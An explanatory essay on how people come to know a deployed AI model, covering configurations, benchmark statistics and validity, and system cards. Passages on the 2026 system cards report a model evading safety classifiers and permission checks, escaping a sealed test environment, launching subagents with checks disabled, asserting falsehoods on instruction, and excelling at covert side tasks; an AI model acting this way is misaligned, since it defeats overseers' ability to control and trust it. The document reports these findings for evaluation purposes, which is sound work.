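# How evaluators and deployers come to know a particular AI model

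## What a deployed model is, and two ways of knowing one

People who test, buy or build on an AI model learn about it in two ways. They read other people's measurements and documents, and they use the model themselves, sometimes for months. Either way, they arrive at claims about one particular model, such as that it writes sound code or that it invents references when it has no answer.

Suppose a company must decide whether to deploy a particular model to its customers. It has a table of scores, a document of about 300 pages in which the developer describes its own tests, and an employee who has worked with the model for two months. The scores show how the model did on tasks also given to other models. The document shows which faults the developer looked for before release and which it found. The employee knows how the model behaves on the company's own kind of work, or at least on the part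 that came up in those two months. These sources may well conflict, and the company then has to work out what each one is evidence about, which depends on what "the model" is.

### Weights, configuration and conversations

A large language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, fixed by training. Software uses the weights to compute which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text, adds it, and repeats the process. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) explains that the system produces each reply anew from the text it receives, which can include the conversation so far, stored memories, retrieved documents, and standing instructions. Users experience one continuous exchange because this computation is too quick to notice.

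People outside the developer interact only with a deployed model, which is the fixed weights together with the configuration used to serve them. The configuration is everything around the weights that shapes behaviour. It includes the system prompt (instructions the operator places before the user's words), the effort setting (how much reasoning the model does before it answers), any tools and memory, safety classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for misuse), routing rules that send some requests to a different model, and the serving software. Changing any of these can change what users see, even if the weights stay the same.

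The same weights also serve many conversations at once, which share no memory unless the configuration supplies it. Philosophers disagree about which of these things a user is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends a similar view, that the individual is the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of which machines run it. A conversation that switches models halfway is a difficult case for this view. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that ordinary users feel able to recognise a model's character without having settled this question.

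An evaluator can also leave the metaphysics open but still faces a practical version of the problem, because evidence from past conversations has to apply to future ones. It applies only to the extent that the weights and configuration stay the same and the new requests resemble the old ones.

### One set of weights, two products

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes them as "two configurations" of one new model, with the same underlying weights. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development, and for distillation, which is the harvesting of a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier triggers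 in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. In the programming interface, the request is blocked and a reason given, unless the developer has set up a fallback. The same biology question can therefore be answered by the new model, answered by Opus 4.8, or blocked.

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as Mythos does. The two products are therefore nearly the same for a firm that drafts contracts. But they differ greatly for a firm that sells laboratory software, because Anthropic routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so an average over all sessions is a poor guide to that firm's sessions.

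Score tables have the same ambiguity. For the card, Anthropic decided test by test whether to examine Mythos, which shows what the weights can do, or Fable, which shows what the public gets, and marked which it used. Its product page for the current version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5.2, which buyers of Fable 5.2 do not get. The page lists both models' scores on a test of scientific research work, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. The fallback model has also changed for flagged biology queries, which now usually go to Opus 5. Flagged cybersecurity queries still go to Opus 4.8.

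The system prompt can contain a safety fix. Anthropic found that the June model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did, and addressed this largely by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer service. A company that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt, and has no reason to assume that it gets the fix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, similarly reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

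A configuration can also change while the model's name stays the same. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Developers protested, and Anthropic replaced the hidden weakening with a visible fallback or refusal. The card's changelog records the switch on June 11, so an AI engineer who tested Fable 5 on launch day had tested a configuration that was replaced by the end of that week.

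### The kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run on many models to compare them. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, consists of difficult programming tasks scored against the standards of high-quality production code. Testers usually report an aggregate score, a single number that summarises many items, and a good aggregate score can hide uneven performance. For example, Fable 5 came first on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that weighs recall of facts against the invention of false ones. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked 15th on the component that measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance.

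A system card is a developer's report, published at release, on a model's tests, known faults and safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its 2026 cards itself, and outside groups ran some. Later, once the model has users, the developer can run an A/B test, giving some users a new version and others the old one, then comparing their reactions. This measures what people do or prefer, which may not reflect whether the answers were right.

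In hands-on testing, a person tries the model with their own prompts and judges the answers. This is informally called "vibe-testing" when both the prompts and the standards of judgement are personal. Companies also do hands-on testing. Before launch, the payments firm Stripe reported that Fable 5 had completed in one day a migration across a 50-million-line codebase that would have taken a team more than two months. Sustained use means working with one model on real tasks for weeks or months, as the colleague has done. The same person often relies on several of these methods at once. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through the card and also reports that the model's comments on a draft were nearly all correct.

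### Acquaintance, skill and tacit knowledge

Philosophers distinguished reading about a thing from dealing with it long before language models existed. Bertrand Russell drew one version of the distinction in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). For Russell, a person is acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, without inference or reliance on known truths, such as the patch of brown they see when looking at a table. A person knows a thing by description when they know it as "the so-and-so", the one object that fits a phrase.

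On Russell's account, even the colleague knows the model only by description, as the reader of the card does. Russell held that we know a physical table only by description, as whatever causes the brown patch we see, and that we know other people's minds only by description too. A friend of Bismarck was acquainted with certain sights and sounds and took them to come from Bismarck. Someone who knows of Bismarck only from history has a description further removed from him, such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire". The colleague is in the friend's position, acquainted with answers on a screen and one step closer to their source than the reader is.

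Even that comparison is imperfect, because a definite description has to fit exactly one thing. "The model that has been answering me" may fit two if a router has been switching between them, a problem Bismarck's friends didn't have. The reader's position also has an advantage. Russell thought description was important chiefly because it takes us beyond private experience, and it can tell the reader about a fault that appears once in ten thousand replies, which most users never see.

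Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, drew a different distinction, between knowing facts and being able to do things. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim. The opponent learns them by heart but still plays badly because he fails to see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. More facts do not help, since applying a fact is itself something people do well or badly. Ryle called merely having knowledge museum-possession, and being able to use it workshop-possession. The distinction applies quite well to models. Someone could memorise a system card and still write poor prompts and check the wrong parts of the answers, while a colleague does both tasks well but cannot state a rule for either.

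But know-how in Ryle's sense is a skill of the person who has it, so the colleague's good results depend on the colleague as well as the model. The company's customers won't start with that skill. A user who has learned to work around a weakness may even stop noticing it.

Philosophers still dispute whether know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the present debate to a 2001 account by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued against Ryle that it is. Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, observe that skill is a way of coming to know facts. A wine-taster, for example, knows through skill at tasting that the wine is a Bordeaux. A practised user's sense that an answer is a bluff could be knowledge of the same sort. If so, it can be tested in the same way as the taster's, by hiding the label and counting the correct calls.

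The third idea, tacit knowledge, comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." We recognize a familiar face at a glance, though any description we could give would fit millions of people. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks but learn to diagnose at the bedside. Users who feel that an answer is typical of one model seem to be doing something similar, and this explains why the colleague's knowledge is so hard to put in a memo. But Polanyi allowed that analysis recovers some, though never all, of the particulars a skill relies on, and a colleague can turn some hunches into test prompts.

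Polanyi's students, however, practise under a teacher who corrects them. Someone working with a model gets corrected only when a failure is visible, as when code does not run. If the colleague spent the two months having the model summarise reports that nobody reread, they may have gained confidence but very little skill.

### A score is a sample of the model's own conduct

A benchmark score is evidence about the particular model tested. Fable 5.2 attempted the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 and scored 49.1%, so the score records its own conduct, as the colleague's two months of experience with it do. People who trust their experience of a model sometimes object that statistics concern groups, while they know the individual. That objection has some force against a base rate, such as when an insurer prices a new driver from other drivers' accidents without having observed the new driver. With a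 benchmark score, the remaining doubt is whether the sample represents the intended use.

That doubt can be large. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of clearly specified tasks and 40% of vague ones. On a benchmark with four clear tasks to every vague one, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. A company whose customers send one clear request to every four vague ones will see 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50%. Both figures are correct for their own mix of tasks, so adding test items would not close the thirty-point gap. With 500 items, the standard error of the benchmark score is already below two points. The colleague's sample probably has a mix closer to the company's, but it is small, and nobody can tally it unless the colleague kept notes.

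Tests also sample a model in a particular configuration, so a score at the highest effort setting is weak evidence about a product that runs at a low one. Some of the evidence in a system card comes from a related model rather than the released one. For several tests on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5 without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. It did not directly compare that version with the final one, but expected their relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable, but it is still an inference from one model to another.

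### Five kinds of claim

How much a sample can support depends on the claim. The examples below come from Anthropic's launch statement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and from its September card.

| Claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| How often something happens | In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 got round safety classifiers or permission checks | A count over a known number of cases from the use in view |
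| Which of two models is better at a task | In blinded comparisons, scientists preferred Mythos 5's biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time | The same tasks and conditions for both, and judges who cannot see the labels |
| What the model tends to do (a disposition) | Mythos 5.1 goes along more often than recent models with instructions to assert falsehoods it judges to be low-harm | Repeated observation in varied circumstances, with the circumstances stated |
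| That a behaviour is possible | Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sealed test environment to read files outside it | One well-documented case |
| Why it happens | The evasions of permission checks served the user's task and no goal of the model's own | An experiment that varies the suspected cause, or evidence from inside the model |

People easily shift from a claim in one row to a claim in another. A single bad answer proves that the behaviour is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. A user who then explains it ("it gets lazy in long sessions") is making a claim from the last row, where the evidence is hardest to get.

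Not having seen a failure is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. Suppose the colleague has had 300 conversations with the model without a failure, and that these are independent random samples of its intended use. At the usual 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would have had only about a 3% chance of appearing in those 300, but would occur about a hundred times in a million customer conversations.

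## What benchmark scores show about one model

Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0. The meaning of that score depends on choices Cognition made when it built and ran the test, and the score is not the percentage of tasks the model solved. Every benchmark involves such choices, and they limit what a company can infer about a model from its score.

### How testers make a score

A benchmark consists of items, which are single questions or tasks. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of coding ability, has 500 of them. Each comes from a problem that somebody reported in an open-source Python project and a developer later fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The model gets the original report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Software then runs two sets of tests that the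 model has not seen, one to check that the problem is gone and the other to check that everything else still works. The model solves the item only if every test passes, and its score is the share of items it solves.

Testers also decide how to present each item to the model. Small changes in wording can change the answer, and two models may swap ranks when a user tests them with their own prompts. Some benchmarks require a particular output format, which a model can get wrong even when its answer is otherwise correct. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found such requirements in about a fifth of them.

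On coding tests, the tester also supplies a scaffold, the software the model uses to open files and run commands. The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself, using the 484 items that work on its systems. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded the scaffold in February 2026, so the same weights could score differently in January and March.

A model's score can also depend on its effort setting. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes running each model five times at every available setting, averaging the five runs, and reporting the highest average, so the published score is a best case across settings.

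Depending on the scoring rule, models can get the same score in different ways. For FrontierCode, Cognition hired maintainers, the developers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to write criteria for each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet for the maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. One model could reach 49.1% by solving about half the tasks perfectly, and another by passing every blocker on 61% of tasks and meeting about four-fifths of the criteria on each. The second model would fail fewer tasks outright, but its solutions would need more cleanup.

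### Sampling error

Even a well-made score would come out a little differently on another set of items. If the items are a random draw from a larger pool, and the model succeeds on a proportion p of that pool, the standard error of a score on n items is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model scores 80% on 500 items, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true rate plausibly lies between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving that range would take 2,000 items.

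Comparing two models is more complicated because both attempt the same items, and only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them. Suppose one model scores 82% and the other 80%, a lead of ten items in 500. If they disagreed on 30 items, splitting them 20 to 10, the standard error of the two-point gap is about 1.1 points, and the lead is probably real. If they disagreed on 100 items, splitting them 55 to 45, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the lead could easily be luck. Score tables usually print only the totals, so readers can't tell which case applies.

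Small benchmarks can be too imprecise to separate models with similar scores. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails. They reported that Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, and Fable 5 in 57. The runs are repeated attempts at 21 tasks, and a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so they provide less information than 63 separate tasks would. The standard error of each success rate is between 3.4 and 5.9 points, while one run changes the rate by only 1.6 points, so the three models are tied on this measure. Kryukov and Petrov also recorded cost and speed, which differed much more. All the runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1 and $120 with Opus 5.

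Developers make claims about small gaps too. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition reported that its new coding model scored 50.0% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, "within one point of Fable 5.1". That set has 100 tasks, so the standard error of each score could be as large as five points. The result supports the claim that the two models are close on this test, but it does not show which is ahead.

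Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The formula also makes most benchmarks look more reliable than they are, because it assumes random sampling, which only 17% of the papers used even in part. Many papers used items that were easy to obtain, such as questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam. Students take AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

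### What an average hides

Two models can get the same score on a benchmark with five categories of 100 items each, even if they fail on different items. Model A answers everything correctly in four categories and fails every item in the fifth, while model B fails 20 items in each category. Both score 400 out of 500, or 80%, with the same standard error. The models are equally accurate for a company whose work is spread evenly over the five categories, but if the work lies entirely in the fifth category, A's accuracy is 0% and B's is 80%.

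A breakdown by category would reveal this, but each category has only a fifth of the items, so its scores are less precise. Model B's 80% in a category of 100 items is uncertain by about eight points each way. A gap of 80 points is still clear, but a gap of ten points between two models in one category could well be chance. Someone who compares enough models across enough categories will find gaps of that size where no real difference exists.

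Published results include milder versions of this example. Cognition reports that SWE-2 and Fable 5.1 scored less than a point apart on FrontierCode 1.1, but 27.3% and 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4. A buyer who saw only the FrontierCode scores would think the two models were interchangeable. Both benchmarks test programming, but Terminal-Bench tasks describe in detail what the program must do, while FrontierCode tasks leave the model to infer much of this from the existing code. Cognition makes both SWE-2 and FrontierCode, so the model's training and the test may reflect the same idea of good work.

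### How much individuality survives in scores

A model's scores on different benchmarks overlap a great deal, so a dozen scores add less information than their number suggests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025, measured this overlap using data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It used each model's best result across reasoning settings and estimated missing scores from the nearest neighbours in the data. It then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models.

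The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and of similar size, so a model that ranks high on it does well on nearly all the benchmarks, and Epoch AI calls it general capability. The second component had positive weights on tests of agentic work, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI also compared the components with components from random data of the same shape. The second was borderline significant by that standard, and the later ones looked like noise.

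On this evidence, a buyer can learn from a row of benchmark scores roughly how capable a model is in general, and perhaps which company made it, but very little about the individual model. However, parts of the method make differences between models harder to detect. Estimating a missing score from neighbouring ones makes models look more alike than they are, and taking the best reasoning setting removes differences between configurations. The analysis also starts from benchmark totals, so models A and B from the five-category example would look identical in it.

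The data also mix old and new models. In a later analysis of correlations between benchmarks, Epoch AI cautioned that including models from a long time range raises the correlations, since "models separated by years differ on almost any task". A company usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other. These models are similar in general capability, so their other differences matter more to the company than the share of the variance those differences explain suggests.

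It is an open question why a single component is so large, and the answer affects how much can be inferred from a score. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, in which case a high score in mathematics is some reason to trust the model with untested work. Or developers may be paying to improve many separate abilities at the same time, in which case a score is little evidence of how well the model will do work the developer had no reason to train for. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second possibility, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

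### Predicting success on a single task

A company mostly wants to know whether the model will handle the next request. An average score cannot predict this, because it assigns every request the same chance of success. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the differences between items that are lost in an average. Their method, ADeLe (from "annotated demand levels"), describes each item by what answering it requires.

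It uses 18 scales. Eleven concern general abilities such as logical reasoning or verbal comprehension, five concern fields of knowledge, and two record how unusual and how long the task is. A written rubric with worked examples defines each level from 0 to 5 and above. For instance, a puzzle about what a character falsely believes might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the items and reached a consensus. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

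To profile a model, the researchers run it on all the items and then analyze one scale at a time. At each level of the scale, they keep only the items whose demands on the other scales are no higher, so that the demand on that scale is the most likely reason for a failure. They plot the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

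Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge by this measure. It got 62% of the items behind that estimate right. That percentage depends on the mix of items as well as on the model, and it would fall below 40% if someone padded the set with copies of its hardest items. The ability would still be 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level and not on how many items the level has.

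Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier for each of 15 models to predict whether the model would solve a given item. Each classifier used the item's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard its answer is to guess. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher chance of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the benchmark average for every item.

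| What the classifier had to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New items from tasks it had trained on | 0.84 |
| Items from tasks it had not seen | 0.81 |
| Items from whole benchmarks it had not seen | 0.75 |

The last row is the most relevant to a company whose requests don't resemble any public benchmark. An AUROC of 0.75 is high enough for deciding which requests to send to a stronger model or a human, but too low to establish that a particular answer is correct. The drop on unseen benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Most current models are reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the weakness to a shortage of items hard enough that the best models fail them.

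Microsoft's summary for general readers, *ADeLe*, describes the result as about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from the preprint's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

The profiles are perhaps more useful for explaining scores that seem to conflict. In the *Nature* version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks, all presented by their makers as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical item on the easiest benchmark, GSM8K, requires level 2, while items on the hardest, OlymMATH Hard, require about 4 or 5. GPQA, where the model scored 59.1%, requires fairly easy reasoning but a lot of scientific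 knowledge. Judging the model's reasoning by its highest or lowest score alone would therefore be misleading.

### Whether a test measures what it is named after

The GPQA result is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A model can fail a "reasoning" test simply because it doesn't know enough chemistry. Zhou and colleagues found that several benchmarks mix abilities in this way. One test, based on civil service exams and presented by its makers as a measure of logical reasoning, also requires considerable competence on most of the other scales. They found the opposite fault in some tests of reasoning about time, whose items cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they barely separate good models from mediocre ones.

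The review by Bean and colleagues shows how common such weaknesses are. Twenty-nine experts read 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks, nearly all from 2020 to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and 31% compared the test with a more realistic setting.

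These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A test can also be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is, and a benchmark of arithmetic problems needs little argument. The finding matters most for benchmarks of broad qualities such as reasoning or safety, because a reader can't tell from the name what the items contain.

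*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmarking's shortcomings from several disciplines and finds the same problem. It also says that developers have incentives to game the results, and that one-off tests of text answers leave out how people and other software interact with a model. A company that reads 20 items from a benchmark before relying on its score will often learn more about construct validity than it can from the paper.

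### From passing tests to usable code

Researchers have checked predictive validity, or how well a test result predicts behaviour outside the test, most thoroughly in coding. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested whether a SWE-bench Verified score of 60% means that a model can resolve 60% of the problems people report in real projects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark and had them review 296 changes written by five models, the newest from 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, that is, accept it into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

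Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68%. METR treated that rate as the maximum, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

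The second study is considerably stronger than METR's earlier comparison, which covered one model and 18 tasks and used METR's own staff as reviewers. It still has limits. METR told the maintainers to ignore the absence of tests they would normally demand, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, which counted against them, since human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of producing mergeable work, and thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems.

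The reasons for rejection also showed differences between models that the score did not. GPT-5 passed the automated tests on 61 of the 95 problems in the sample and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in code quality, such as following a project's conventions. A developer who had worked with both for a month would probably have noticed the difference.

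METR's study took the automated tests as they were, but OpenAI examined them for its February 2026 statement. It audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions for trivial reasons. For example, one problem's tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so working solutions that use another name fail.

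OpenAI selected problems that models struggle with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It does imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16%, are faulty. Before the audit, Epoch AI had estimated the share of flawed problems at 5% to 10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If the faulty problems can be solved only by luck or prior knowledge, a model without that knowledge could not score much above 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%.

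The second fault is contamination, which raises scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and some were in the models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly, which account for about six points of its score. In at least one of these cases, its written reasoning drew on release notes for the later version of the software. OpenAI competes in these rankings, but it published evidence against its own model as well as the others.

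OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. The best models' scores on its public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones. Models can pass some broken tasks because the tests accept incomplete solutions.

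Cognition designed FrontierCode to avoid both problems by keeping the tasks private and using maintainers' criteria that cover matters ordinary tests miss. Lu and colleagues describe a task that required sending every warning message in a program through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long message and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see no difference, but the solution fails a blocking criterion because a later change to the function would separate the first line from the rest.

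The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), adds larger tasks and criteria for thoroughness. For example, if a prompt mentions a bug in one place, a thorough solution also fixes the same bug elsewhere. The scores below are for each model's best effort setting.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
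| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 was 4.6 points behind Opus 5.5 on the older version and is 21.6 points behind on the newer one. The gap probably grew because the older test had too few tasks that only the strongest models could do. It is less likely that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older test, because SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Cognition did not make, and Kimi K3 fell by slightly more. The gap between two scores therefore depends heavily on how difficult the tasks are, so a five-point lead can mean different things on different benchmarks.

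FrontierCode's criteria are closer than automated tests to what a software team cares about, but they still rest on individual judgement. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted. A language model applies some of FrontierCode's criteria, and it can misjudge. A company whose standards differ from these maintainers' may rank the models differently.

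### What benchmarks do well

Even with these faults, benchmarks do things that personal experience can't. The colleague who spent two months with one model can't repeat those months with its rival, on the same tasks and with the same initial ignorance. A benchmark gives every model the same items, and another tester with access to them can repeat the run. It can also cover kinds of work that no single user would try.

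Benchmarks are also cheap to run. Running Kryukov and Petrov's whole set of Rails tasks on Fable 5.1 cost $75, and the median run took about five minutes. Building a good benchmark takes a lot of work, with each of FrontierCode's original 150 tasks taking more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time, but evaluators can reuse that work for every model they test later.

Benchmarks also tend to agree about large differences. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Including both old and new models inflates these figures, but the gap between an old model and a new one is also the kind of difference a buyer can rely on. Of the eight models in Cognition's full comparison, the same two lead on both versions of FrontierCode and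 the same two come last. If a model trails by 28 points, as Kimi K3 does behind Opus 5.5 on the newer version, a company needs a specific reason to expect the reverse on its own code. A lead of one or two points is almost no reason to prefer one model over the other, and price or a trial on the company's own work is a better basis for choosing.

Finally, other people can correct a benchmark. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty problems in SWE-bench because its items and tests were public, whereas nobody can check a colleague's memory of two months this way. However, published items can leak into training data. Cognition avoids this by keeping its tasks private, but outsiders then can't examine them, so buyers depend on Cognition's own quality checks.

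## What system cards and outside reviews show

Benchmark scores fill a small part of a system card. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic spends 40 of about 210 pages on capabilities. The longest chapter, at 49 pages, covers alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Public leaderboards include little of the alignment material, so a company that wants it has to rely on what Anthropic reports.

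### What a card rests on

The September card has seven main chapters, and they rest on quite different evidence.

| Chapter | Main evidence | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Trials with human participants, automated tests, measures of how much the model speeds up AI research | Anthropic, with outside tests by METR |
| Cybersecurity | Benchmarks, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) | Anthropic and outside testers |
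| Harmful requests | Prepared prompts and longer conversations, some harmful and some harmless | Anthropic |
| Agentic safety | Malicious tasks, and hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads | Anthropic and outside red-teamers |
| Alignment | An automated audit, monitoring of staff use, review of training records, study of the model's internal workings | Mostly Anthropic |
| Model welfare | Interviews with the model, and the feelings it expresses in training and use | Anthropic |
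| Capabilities | Benchmarks, many of them built by other organisations | Mostly Anthropic |

In the automated audit, one AI model sets up a situation and plays the user, the model under test responds, and another model scores the transcript for faults such as deception. Anthropic can repeat the audit for every new model, which makes it useful for comparisons. For instance, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5. However, the audit misses any fault that the first model doesn't provoke or the scoring model doesn't detect. Anthropic discusses these blind spots in a separate subsection.

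Monitoring of staff use covers real work, which the audit only imitates. It found very rare cases of Mythos 5.1 starting subagents (helper copies that take on part of a task) with permission checks switched off. But Anthropic's staff aren't typical customers, so monitoring their use could easily miss a fault that appears only in legal or medical work. The interviews are the least direct evidence in the card. In them, Mythos 5.1 most often raises the concern that its own answers may not be valid, since training may have shaped them.

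Anthropic then uses judgement to turn these results into ratings, such as "low" risk. For the later Mythos 5.2 card, it had teams work on hard research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model was still below its next threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of a long series of commentaries on system cards, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have changed it. Without that number, readers can't check how Anthropic concluded that the improved model was still below the threshold.

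### Testimony from an interested party

Readers cannot repeat most of these tests. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the monitoring of its staff, and only selected evaluators get to test versions without the safety training. For most of the results, readers therefore have to rely on the account of Anthropic, which knows more about the model than anyone else but also earns money from selling it.

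A developer's admissions about its own model deserve more weight than its reassurances. In the September card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It had little commercial reason to do so. Anthropic also states that its monitoring found no sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, but that statement is only as reliable as the monitoring, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

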